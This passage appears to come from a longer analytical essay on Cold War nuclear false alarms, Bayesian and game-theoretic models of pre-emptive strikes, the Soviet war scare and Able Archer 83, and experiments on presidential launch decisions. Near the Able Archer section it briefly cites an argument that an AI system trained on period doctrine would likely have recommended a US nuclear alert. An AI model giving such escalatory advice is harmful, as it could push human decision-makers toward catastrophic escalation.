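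NORAD then installed software to catch the fault and ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. On the afternoon of June 6 the fault returned and the software failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the Maryland center's showed 2,020. According to a memo in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the figures, and officers did not escalate the episode to a threat assessment conference. SAC crews still ran to their bombers and started the engines, although everyone involved knew the system had produced a false warning three days earlier. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display.

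Randomly inserted twos do not obviously explain a display of 9,000 missiles or of 6. Brown later told Carter in writing that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The deeper fault was a design that had NORAD sending out messages that looked like attack reports all day long, while its own staff had no screen showing what the other command posts were receiving. NORAD changed the message format and added such a screen. SAC's duty officers had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, but under most conditions they now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

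Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. They defended the order to start the bombers' engines as prudent and reversible. Brown told Carter there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data. But he had also written privately that the failures weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he considered the situation very serious.

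Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studied these alarms in *The Limits of Safety*, is more critical. As the National Security Archive summarizes his argument, officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes for organizational failures, and they were too quick to call the system foolproof. The same false alarm might have gone worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Sagan's objection is compatible with Hart and Goldwater's finding about June 1980. The officers had sensors that detected no missiles, a calm week and an implausible display. It is impossible to tell from the record how they would have done without those advantages.

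The senators and Brown also worried about the opposite mistake. Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided the data were false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real warning.

### Brzezinski's night-time call

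Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, told the best-known story from these years in his 1996 memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to call the president, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

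The accounts disagree about the date of the call. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection put it on November 9, 1979. Brzezinski told Politico in 2013 that it came on November 19, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. The journalist Eric Schlosser, in a New Yorker article quoted by Boing Boing (2016), dated it to June 3, 1980, and gave the first number as 220.

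November 9 is very unlikely because Sagan says that alarm began at 8:50 in the morning. Hart and Goldwater list no threat assessment conference for November 19. The June 3 alarm came in the early hours, as in the story, and the screens showed 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles, close to the numbers in the story.

Odom's notes, which the National Security Archive published in 2020, make even that date doubtful. He wrote of June 3, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." He seems to have been listening to a conference, and he did not mention waking anyone. White House staff normally connected Odom at the level of a threat assessment conference, and on June 3 the duty officer called that conference only after the command posts had decided that the data were false. Odom would have had little reason by then to report an all-out attack. Brzezinski answered Carter's questions that week in *Missile Warning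 Incident*. He described the cause as a mystery that had disturbed the Pentagon but wrote nothing about receiving a call.

If Odom did wake Brzezinski, he most likely did so on June 3, 1980. The details of the three calls and the single minute to spare rest on Brzezinski's memory, and over time he could have mixed in parts of Odom's real and frightening call of October 1979. Writers who cite the story as proof that Carter's adviser nearly set off a retaliation are relying on the weakest evidence from the period.

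### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Soon after midnight, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more.

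Within about five minutes, Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors. He told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the satellites, which the military had rushed into service. He was far from certain. Soviet ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, found nothing, confirming that he was right. Investigators concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the heat of rocket engines. There is no well-documented account of Soviet nuclear forces moving in response.

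Many writers credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations rejected this in 2006, when an American group honored him in New York. It said that no one could have decided to launch based on a single source of data, and that ground radars and other systems would have had to confirm the attack. Pavel Podvig, who denies that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning posture, also considers the popular version too simple. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and he passed his assessment to superiors who would have had radar data before any missiles arrived. Bruce Blair, by contrast, thought the night was perhaps the closest the world had come to an accidental nuclear war, because the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate quickly.

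The disagreement is mostly about what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack, and no document settles it. The sceptics are right that several steps remained between his report and a launch. But his report shaped what his superiors believed in the minutes before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, and that month they were inclined to expect the worst.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

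On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a large, fast, multistage rocket climbing from a region where American submarines patrolled. Its early path resembled a Trident submarine missile's, and Russian planners had long feared that a single such missile might explode high overhead to blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

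The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to communicate with his commanders in a nuclear attack. Within minutes, the radar crews determined that the rocket was heading out to sea, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

The 1995 Norwegian rocket incident is often described as the only time the leader of a nuclear power has activated a nuclear briefcase in response to a possible attack. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, argued in a 1997 memo, *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, that Western writers had exaggerated the danger. The system alerted the president early, while officers were still checking, as it was designed to do. Russia was also on fairly good terms with the United States, and a single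 rocket did not look much like the start of a war. On this reading, activating the briefcase was a precaution, much like SAC starting its bombers' engines. The case is still troubling because advance notice, the normal safeguard for a peaceful launch, did not get through the Russian bureaucracy.

### Bayes' rule for an alarm

Brown, Petrov and Sokov were all partly reasoning from how likely an attack was before the alarm came. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how to combine that prior likelihood with the reliability of the alarm:

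P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ (P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack))

The left side is the probability of an attack once the alarm has sounded. On the right, the top line is the probability of a true alarm, and the part in parentheses is the probability of any alarm, true or false.

Suppose that a warning system never misses an attack but produces one serious false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, a thousand years would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so only about 0.1 percent of alarms would indicate a real attack.

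Now suppose that a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 10 percent in a single week. The chance of a false alarm that week is about 1 in 52, or 1.9 percent. With the same sensors and screen as before, the chance that an alarm is true is now 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.019), or about 85 percent. A president who launched on that alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in seven.

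A second sensor changes these figures a great deal. In the table, this sensor is a radar assumed to detect 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirm 1 percent of false alarms.

| Chance that the alarm is true | Ordinary year | Crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites report an attack, no radar data yet | 0.1% | 85% |
| Radar then finds nothing | 0.001% | 5.5% |
| Radar then confirms the attack | 9% | 99.8% |

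In an ordinary year, an attack would be unlikely even if two sensors both reported one. In the crisis week, if radar detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 85 percent to 5.5 percent, but for land-based missiles the radar data arrive only about ten minutes after launch. The most dangerous time for the president is before then, when the crisis has made the alarm believable and the best evidence against it isn't yet available.

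The calculation depends on the two sensors failing independently. In June 1980 a single device fed all the screens, so officers would have been wrong to count alarms at three command posts as three independent pieces of evidence. Odom's call in October 1979 shows a related problem. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system," which describes how seldom the radar was wrong. To judge how likely an attack was, Odom also had to consider how improbable a single missile aimed at the sea off Oregon would be.

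Nobody can measure the chance of an attack in a given week, so the 10 percent is a guess that a frightened leader would have to make. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because both sides move forces and test equipment more often. If the false alarm rate rose tenfold, the 85 percent chance that an alarm is true would fall to about 37 percent. If better sensors cut the rate to one false alarm every ten years, an alarm in the crisis week would be true 98 percent of the time, and a leader would have more reason to act on it.

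### Alarms that outlast the time to decide

Officers clear up nearly every false alarm if they have enough time, but some alarms take longer than others. The danger comes from an alarm that is still unresolved when leaders believe they must launch their missiles or lose them. In 1986 Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott estimated the resulting risk of war in *Accidental Nuclear War*, an article in the Journal of Peace Research. They treated false alarms as random events and used NORAD's figures for how often they occurred. They assumed that leaders would seriously consider launching on an unresolved alarm only if they were already in a grave crisis. They concluded that the risk of accidental war was very low in normal times but could rise sharply in a long crisis.

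A simplified version shows why. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and a fraction q of them outlast the time available, then the chance of at least one unresolved alarm in a crisis lasting t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−λqt)

NORAD evaluated 78 possible threats in 1979, a rate that would produce 6 in a four-week crisis. This illustration assumes that officers need two minutes on average to resolve one, with long cases increasingly rare (an exponential distribution). If they have 22 minutes, roughly what satellites allow against a land-based missile, the chance that at least one alarm in the crisis is still unresolved at the deadline is about 0.01 percent. If they have 7 minutes, as against a submarine missile, the chance is about 17 percent, more than a thousand times higher.

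The two-minute average is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. At one minute, the 17 percent falls to about half a percent. Among the serious alarms, the March 1980 conference lasted five minutes, and Brown gave just under six for November 1979. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, recorded a seven-minute conference in June 1978 after a radar system's computer made a mistake. These were the hardest cases, and most others ended sooner, but they took about as long as a president might have in a submarine attack. After the chip failures, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to build forces and communications that could survive an attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his choosing and not in the "five or ten minutes" that NORAD provided.

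An unresolved alarm leads to war only if a leader believes it and decides to fire. In a 2013 study of the United States and Russia in Science & Global Security, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler tried to include that step. They also treated alarms as random events, and multiplied the rate of alarms by the chance of passing each stage between a first report and a launch. Because many inputs were uncertain, they ran the model over wide ranges of values. Their central estimates of the risk of inadvertent war were on the order of 1 percent a year, but the plausible range was from a small fraction of that to several percent.

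The least certain input is the probability that leaders would launch after an alarm reached them. When Hart and Goldwater wrote, American officers had never taken an alarm as far as a missile attack conference, so the data contain no case from which to estimate this probability. The models also assume a steady rate of alarms, but NORAD repaired each fault it found and then encountered new ones.

The absence of an accidental war only loosely limits these estimates. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one is about 64 percent, so the Cold War's peaceful outcome is little evidence against that figure. At 7 percent a year, the chance is about 4 percent, so the same outcome counts heavily against the top of the range.

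## Why a side that does not want war may strike first

Whether leaders would launch on an alarm depends heavily on what they think the other side is about to do. Leaders who expect an attack may strike first even if they much prefer peace and suspect that the other side does too.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, or because he thinks the homeowner expects him to. In Schelling's version for governments, one side reasons "so he thinks we shall; so he will;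 so we must" and concludes that it has to attack first.

A side that does not want war has reason to strike first only if going first brings some advantage. Schelling assumed that both sides would prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. He saw the same problem between business partners who might both run off with the firm's money because each suspects the other of planning to.

A small calculation shows how much fear is enough. Suppose that peace costs a country nothing, striking first costs it a, and being struck first costs it b, which is larger. Its leaders think the other side will attack with probability p. If they strike, they pay a for certain. If they wait, they pay b with probability p and otherwise nothing, which averages p × b. Striking first is therefore cheaper when:

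p > a/b

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960).

Suppose a side loses b = 100 if the enemy strikes first, and 60 if it strikes first itself, because many enemy weapons would survive to hit back. Its leaders do better to strike only if they think an attack is more than 60 percent likely. If new weapons let them destroy more of the enemy's force and cut the loss from striking first to 20, a chance of just over 20 percent is enough, even though neither side has become more hostile.

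Each side also has to consider the other's threshold for striking. Suppose two countries, Red and Blue, would suffer the same losses in each outcome. Blue's leaders think there is a 15 percent chance that Red wants a war and will attack regardless. If Red prefers peace, there is still some chance, x, that it will strike because it is afraid of Blue. The total chance of a Red attack is then 0.15 + 0.85x.

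| Cost of striking first (a), with b at 100 | Threshold (a/b) | How likely a peaceful Red must be to strike out of fear before Blue does better to strike |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 6% |

With the threshold at 0.6, Blue would have reason to strike only if it thought a peaceful Red was more likely than not to strike out of fear. At 0.2, a 6 percent suspicion is enough. Red's leaders can make the same calculation about Blue. If they think Blue may hold that suspicion, they have a reason to strike, which would make Blue's suspicion correct.

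A high threshold on one side is not enough to keep the peace. If Blue's threshold is 60 percent and Red's is 20 percent, Red will strike once it thinks Blue is more than 20 percent likely to attack. If Blue realizes that Red has reached this point, it will expect an attack and pass its own threshold too.

The calculation leaves out the choices between all-out attack and doing nothing. Leaders can disperse their forces, raise the alert or call the other capital, and they can often wait for better evidence. Nobody can measure p. Averages also hide how likely a first strike is to be needless. Suppose that b is 100 million of a country's own people and a is 20 million. If its leaders think an attack is 25 percent likely, striking first saves 5 million lives on average. But by the same estimate, there is a 75 percent chance that they would bring about 20 million deaths at home to prevent an attack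 that was never coming. The calculation also leaves out the people they would kill abroad.

Ellsberg called such a framework, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions." He complained that officials who rejected abstract models as too simple then used cruder ones without noticing.

### How fear can compound

Schelling asked whether a spiral of suspicion could make two rational opponents more dangerous than their original reasons for suspicion would. In his main model, the spiral could not increase the danger gradually. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. Peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being attacked by surprise −0.5.

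When the chance of an irrational attack was 20 percent on each side, both did best to wait, and the danger stayed at its original level. Both attacked when the chance was 80 percent on each side, and also when it was 80 percent on one side and 20 percent on the other. Fear of the other side's fear added no danger unless the chance was above 50 percent, in which case war was certain.

If Red and Blue knew that each had only a 15 percent chance of attacking and a threshold of 20 percent, both would wait under Schelling's rule. They are in danger because neither can be sure what the other believes.

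Fear can also build gradually if people react nervously instead of calculating. The homeowner's fright makes him more likely to shoot. The burglar notices and becomes more frightened, which frightens the homeowner further.

Schelling described how warning systems can lead even rational governments to increase each other's fear of attack. Officers may mistake a seagull for an enemy plane or an enemy plane for a seagull, and unless their sensors improve, making one error less common makes the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will therefore accept weaker evidence that one is coming, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other government then has more to fear, and so has reason to accept weaker evidence too.

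Suppose each side has a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake and adds to it half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Each side's chance of attacking rises from 2 percent to 3, then to 3.5, and settles at 4. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, it settles at 20 percent, the lower threshold for a deliberate strike. If each adds the full amount, it keeps climbing. In Schelling's more detailed equations, the chances could also either settle or keep climbing, depending partly on how the warning systems traded false alarms against missed attacks.

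### "Use them or lose them"

Much of the advantage of going first comes from weapons that an enemy could destroy before they are fired. A powerful missile at a known and poorly protected site gives both sides a reason to strike early, because its owner may lose it by waiting and the enemy can remove a threat by attacking it. Strategists call the owner's dilemma "use them or lose them." Vulnerable command posts create similar pressure to give orders early.

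The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in 1959 that American forces might be dangerously exposed. In Ellsberg's summary, the United States might be able to retaliate only weakly, and the Soviet Union would then suffer less than Russians had in past wars.

Following Wohlstetter, Ellsberg examined a proposal to put more American missiles in Europe, at fixed, unprotected sites and with slow launch procedures. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to Moscow's losses if it struck first, and therefore little to deterrence. But they would be very useful in an American first strike, so they would increase Moscow's losses if it waited and was attacked. If Moscow's b rose from 100 to 150 while its a stayed at 60, its threshold for striking first would fall from 60 percent to 40 percent.

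The American threshold would fall too, because an American first strike would work better and Soviet leaders would know it. Ellsberg feared that at a low threshold, attacking could seem rational even in response to the very ambiguous warnings that any warning system occasionally produces. American officers later faced several such warnings in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Submarines relieve this pressure on both sides, since neither can expect to destroy the other's. If striking first saved a country nothing, a would equal b and the threshold would be 100 percent, so even leaders certain of an attack would gain nothing by going first. Ellsberg listed Polaris submarines, bombers on airborne alert, and missiles in hardened or mobile launchers as ways to protect weapons. He favored protection that did not make weapons much better at disarming an opponent. Submarines help only while they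 stay hidden, so strategists worry about AI that could track them.

A country should also want its opponent's weapons to be safe from attack. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, a government might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise.

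Schelling also pointed out that limits on missile numbers could make a surprise attack easier. Suppose that a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy can expect to reduce them to 100 by firing 200. If it has 400, the enemy needs 800 to reduce them to 100, or two for each target. If it has 800, the enemy needs 2,400, or three for each target. A treaty that limited both sides to 200 missiles could therefore let each disarm the other, which neither could do if both had 800.

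### Pre-emption in war plans

Both superpowers considered pre-emption. According to the National Security Archive, the first integrated American war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in the fall of 1960, included pre-emptive as well as retaliatory strikes. American commanders wanted the option of hitting Soviet nuclear forces and command centers if intelligence showed that Moscow was preparing to attack. They would have looked for signs such as the dispersal of nuclear forces, but a government that feared an attack might also disperse its forces to protect them.

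President Kennedy doubted that pre-emption could work. Late in his presidency, he heard a briefing on what would happen if either side struck first, which put American casualties at 30 million, more than he had heard before. Soviet retaliation would be devastating even after an American first strike, and Kennedy remarked that pre-emption was "not possible for us." In the calculation, *a* was far too high. American planners kept the option anyway, and the Archive reported in 2019 that it was still in the war plans.

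Soviet planners also considered pre-emption, but thought American nuclear forces were too widely dispersed to destroy in a single blow. Pre-emption was more prominent in their plans for a war in Europe. In exercises, Soviet forces regularly simulated using nuclear weapons to forestall a large NATO nuclear strike that seemed imminent.

### Operation RYAN

By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders had reason to think they were the more vulnerable side. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described their position in detail in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), after a year-long review that included interviews with more than 75 American and British officials.

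About 95 percent of the Soviet silo missile force could launch within minutes, but no long-range bombers stood on runway alert, and only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were on patrol or in transit. Moscow had also learned from an American spy ring how successfully the US Navy tracked those submarines. Submarines therefore gave Soviet leaders much less reassurance than they gave American leaders. At most three political leaders could authorize a Soviet launch, and in most cases they would have had no more than ten minutes to choose a response.

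NATO was also about to deploy the Pershing II, a fast and accurate American missile, in West Germany. Soviet analysts calculated that it would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources gave it a range of 2,500 kilometers, but its actual range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. Whether or not Soviet leaders fully believed the higher figure, the missile seemed to make waiting more dangerous, as in Ellsberg's earlier example.

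In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told KGB officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence made searching for signs of an attack their top priority. The effort was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

The historian Simon Miles lists some of the proposed signs in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020). Officers abroad were to watch for full parking lots at government buildings, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and officials leaving dinners abruptly. Museums might close to move their treasures to safety.

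RYAN had a weakness similar to that of Schelling's warning system. From 1983, KGB stations had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. In London, according to the Board, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was near, but they sent alarming reports anyway to satisfy Moscow. Headquarters had asked for the reports because it feared an attack, and it could then read them as evidence that the fear was justified.

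The KGB also had a computer model called VRYAN. Its analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever became decisively superior, so they tried to measure how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, which about 200 KGB employees kept up to date. It set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to that.

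| Soviet score | What it meant, according to the Board |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

According to one report to the Board, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of its score falling below 40. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, had based plans on the score or that the model was tied to any military plan. The Board suspected that the leaders trusted the model partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Even an accurate score would have been poor evidence of an American attack, because a country can be far stronger than its rival without wanting to start a war.

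Soviet commanders were shortening their forces' reaction times. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be ready to launch within four hours of an order, and by the mid-1980s they could launch within 20 minutes. In January 1983, the military added a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. These steps made Soviet forces harder to catch unprepared, but an American analyst could also have read them as preparations to attack.

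### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In that year's scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons, and NATO responded with a limited nuclear strike and then an all-out one. Officers tested new message procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

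The Soviet reaction was unusually strong. The Warsaw Pact flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Soviet commanders suspended other flights from November 4 to 10, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. On November 8 or 9, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on a higher alert at American bases and look for signs of a nuclear attack.

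Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed the leaders' public warnings as propaganda. The Board strongly disagreed. It wrote that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger," and that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack. But it admitted it could not easily judge how deep this concern was.

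The Board also criticized the analysts' reasoning. It wanted them to consider how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Soviet fear might have looked less likely than propaganda in 1984, but ignoring real fear would have been more dangerous than mistaking propaganda for fear.

Other reviewers also took the fear seriously. In a study for the CIA (1997), agency historian Benjamin Fischer judged that the scare reflected genuine fears more than disinformation. When the Board's report became public, the National Security Archive (2015) said it showed the war scare had been real.

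### The case against a near-war

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer concealed an attack and never considered striking first. He drew on East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet documents, and on interviews with former Soviet officials. He thinks earlier writers relied too heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. Gordievsky described a telegram suggesting the countdown to war might have begun, but no copy has turned up in the archives.

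In Miles's account, RYAN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The Warsaw Pact services did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's description of a working computer model that sent regular reports to the Politburo. Miles and the Board may partly be describing different things, since a program could compare national strength for years before anyone built a reliable detector of war preparations.

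Warsaw Pact officers also had good information about the exercise. East German military intelligence knew the scenario in advance, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A Soviet general later said that his side monitored NATO's nuclear release communications and believed it would recognize a real order. Miles points out that the alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use. Soviet commanders would have been unlikely to end the alert then if they had feared that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike.

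The Politburo's behavior also supports Miles. It held an emergency meeting after the Soviet air force shot down the Korean airliner in September, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic affairs. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. Miles adds that the General Staff quickly accepted Stanislav Petrov's judgment that the September satellite alarm was false, and he would not expect that from officers who were sure an attack was coming.

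This evidence has limits too. Many Soviet records remain closed, and former officials may have misremembered events or had reasons to play them down. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and working from bed, so the Politburo's agenda may not show everything that worried him. However, his security detail recalled no emergency visits during the exercise.

Andropov's own remarks about American intentions were mixed. Less than two months after warning his officers about a first strike in 1981, he told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war." He expected Washington to seek enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way without fighting.

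Interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with former Soviet officials are also mixed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) highlights the contractor's finding that American analysts had understated Moscow's fear of a first strike. In the same interviews, however, a senior adviser to the Soviet General Staff remembered great tension in 1983 but denied there had been a "war scare."

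Soviet officials could have feared an American first strike for years without expecting one that week. Miles has the better evidence on whether Soviet leaders nearly ordered an attack in November 1983, but the Board is more convincing about their sense of vulnerability and the unusual alert among air units. The Soviet threshold for striking first may have been dangerously low, but good intelligence seems to have kept Moscow's estimate of p even lower.

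An American response could have raised that estimate. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned during the exercise that Soviet aircraft in East Germany were on heightened alert, and he advised his commander not to raise the American alert in return. The Board thought he and his colleagues had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be. Perroots later learned that air units in Poland had also prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this during the exercise.

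Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time would probably have recommended at least an American nuclear alert during this episode. Nobody can test that claim, and the article accepts the account of Soviet fear that Miles disputes. But a higher American alert would have been risky even if Miles is right. Soviet officers were calm largely because they could tell that NATO's preparations were simulated, and an alert would have shown them real preparations.

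## How people decide in the time available

Able Archer lasted five days, but an American president warned of incoming missiles would have only minutes to decide and would not have to consult anyone. Nobody can countermand a legal launch order, as the disarmament campaign Back from the Brink points out in Beyond Nuclear International's *Madmen and the bomb* (2026). Officers can refuse an illegal order, but they would have very little time to judge whether it was illegal. The main argument for giving one person this power is speed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports the argument that sole authority has little benefit when time is not critical.

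Duty officers constantly practice responding to a warning. Presidents receive a briefing on the procedure when they take office, but officials usually stand in for them in drills. Jimmy Carter was an exception and took part in some. According to Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), people in a crisis use mental shortcuts and often decide by gut feeling. An experienced firefighter's gut feeling may be worth trusting, but no president has ever had to decide whether to launch in response to a warning.

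### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation of the launch decision. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the president's identification card. They collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project.

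A participant in a virtual-reality simulation plays the president. An alarm sounds, a voice announces a national emergency, and a military officer leads the participant out. The participant then learns that missiles are on their way and, with advisers there to answer questions, has to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles destroy the American silos. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a 15-minute clock and three options, the mildest of which would kill 5 to 15 million people. Weiner's interview with Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, gives seven or eight minutes, which may be the time left after the evacuation and briefing. That would match the seven minutes a real president might have in a submarine attack.

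Two-thirds of the participants launched, even when advisers warned them that the alarm might be false. Riles doesn't break this figure down by option, or between students and professionals. Weiner's explanation is that people under pressure fell back on the language and habits of the institutions around them, and tried to protect the missiles more than human lives. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) archives transcripts of what the participants did, along with interviews from afterwards. In a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt described the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide in the rational way American policy assumes.

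The two-thirds figure is not an estimate of how likely a president is to launch. The participants knew that nobody would die, and most had never advised on a nuclear strike, let alone held office. A president facing real deaths might be more careful, or might be frightened into deciding less carefully. The scenario also begins with a warning serious enough to reach the president as a probable attack, which American officers had never issued when the Senate investigated the false alarms in 1980. The project's main sponsor, Global Zero, campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, and its *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* presented an early version as a credible first-hand experience of the decision. The result is still reasonable evidence that educated people, some with policy experience, can decide within minutes to kill millions on a warning they know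 to be uncertain.

Someone who was sure the attack was real and believed that a threat to retaliate must be kept could rationally defend launching. The participants' reasons for launching are more worrying than the share who launched. Saving the silo missiles matters little when the submarines would survive, and a person with more time might have noticed that.

### What is on the menu

All three options in the simulation were strikes, so a participant who didn't want to launch had to reject all of them. Weiner later tested the effect of this in a separate survey experiment. She told Scientific American that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was on the list (*In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*). Many of those who switched had otherwise chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a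 Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that when the option is left out, most people choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. Some of the two-thirds who launched in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation may therefore have done so because the list didn't include "don't launch."

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) gives more detailed figures. Its authors include the psychologist Paul Slovic and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command. They asked nearly 3,000 Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that could be ended by a nuclear strike on civilians. One group first chose between continuing the war and a strike that would kill 2 million Iranians. The researchers then added a third option, a smaller strike that would kill 100,000.

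| Choice | Larger strike only | Both strikes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the ground war | 72.4% | 60.0% |
| Strike killing 100,000 | Not offered | 34.9% |
| Strike killing 2 million | 27.6% | 5.1% |

When people first considered a large nuclear strike, adding a less terrible, smaller one raised support for using nuclear weapons from 27.6 to 40 percent. One respondent who changed sides called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain." When another group considered the smaller strike first, adding the larger one hardly changed total support, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. Scientific American compares the effect to the decoy pricing of popcorn, in which a seller adds a poor option to make another look good. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* rejects that explanation for the rise to 40 percent, because people moved to the added option itself.

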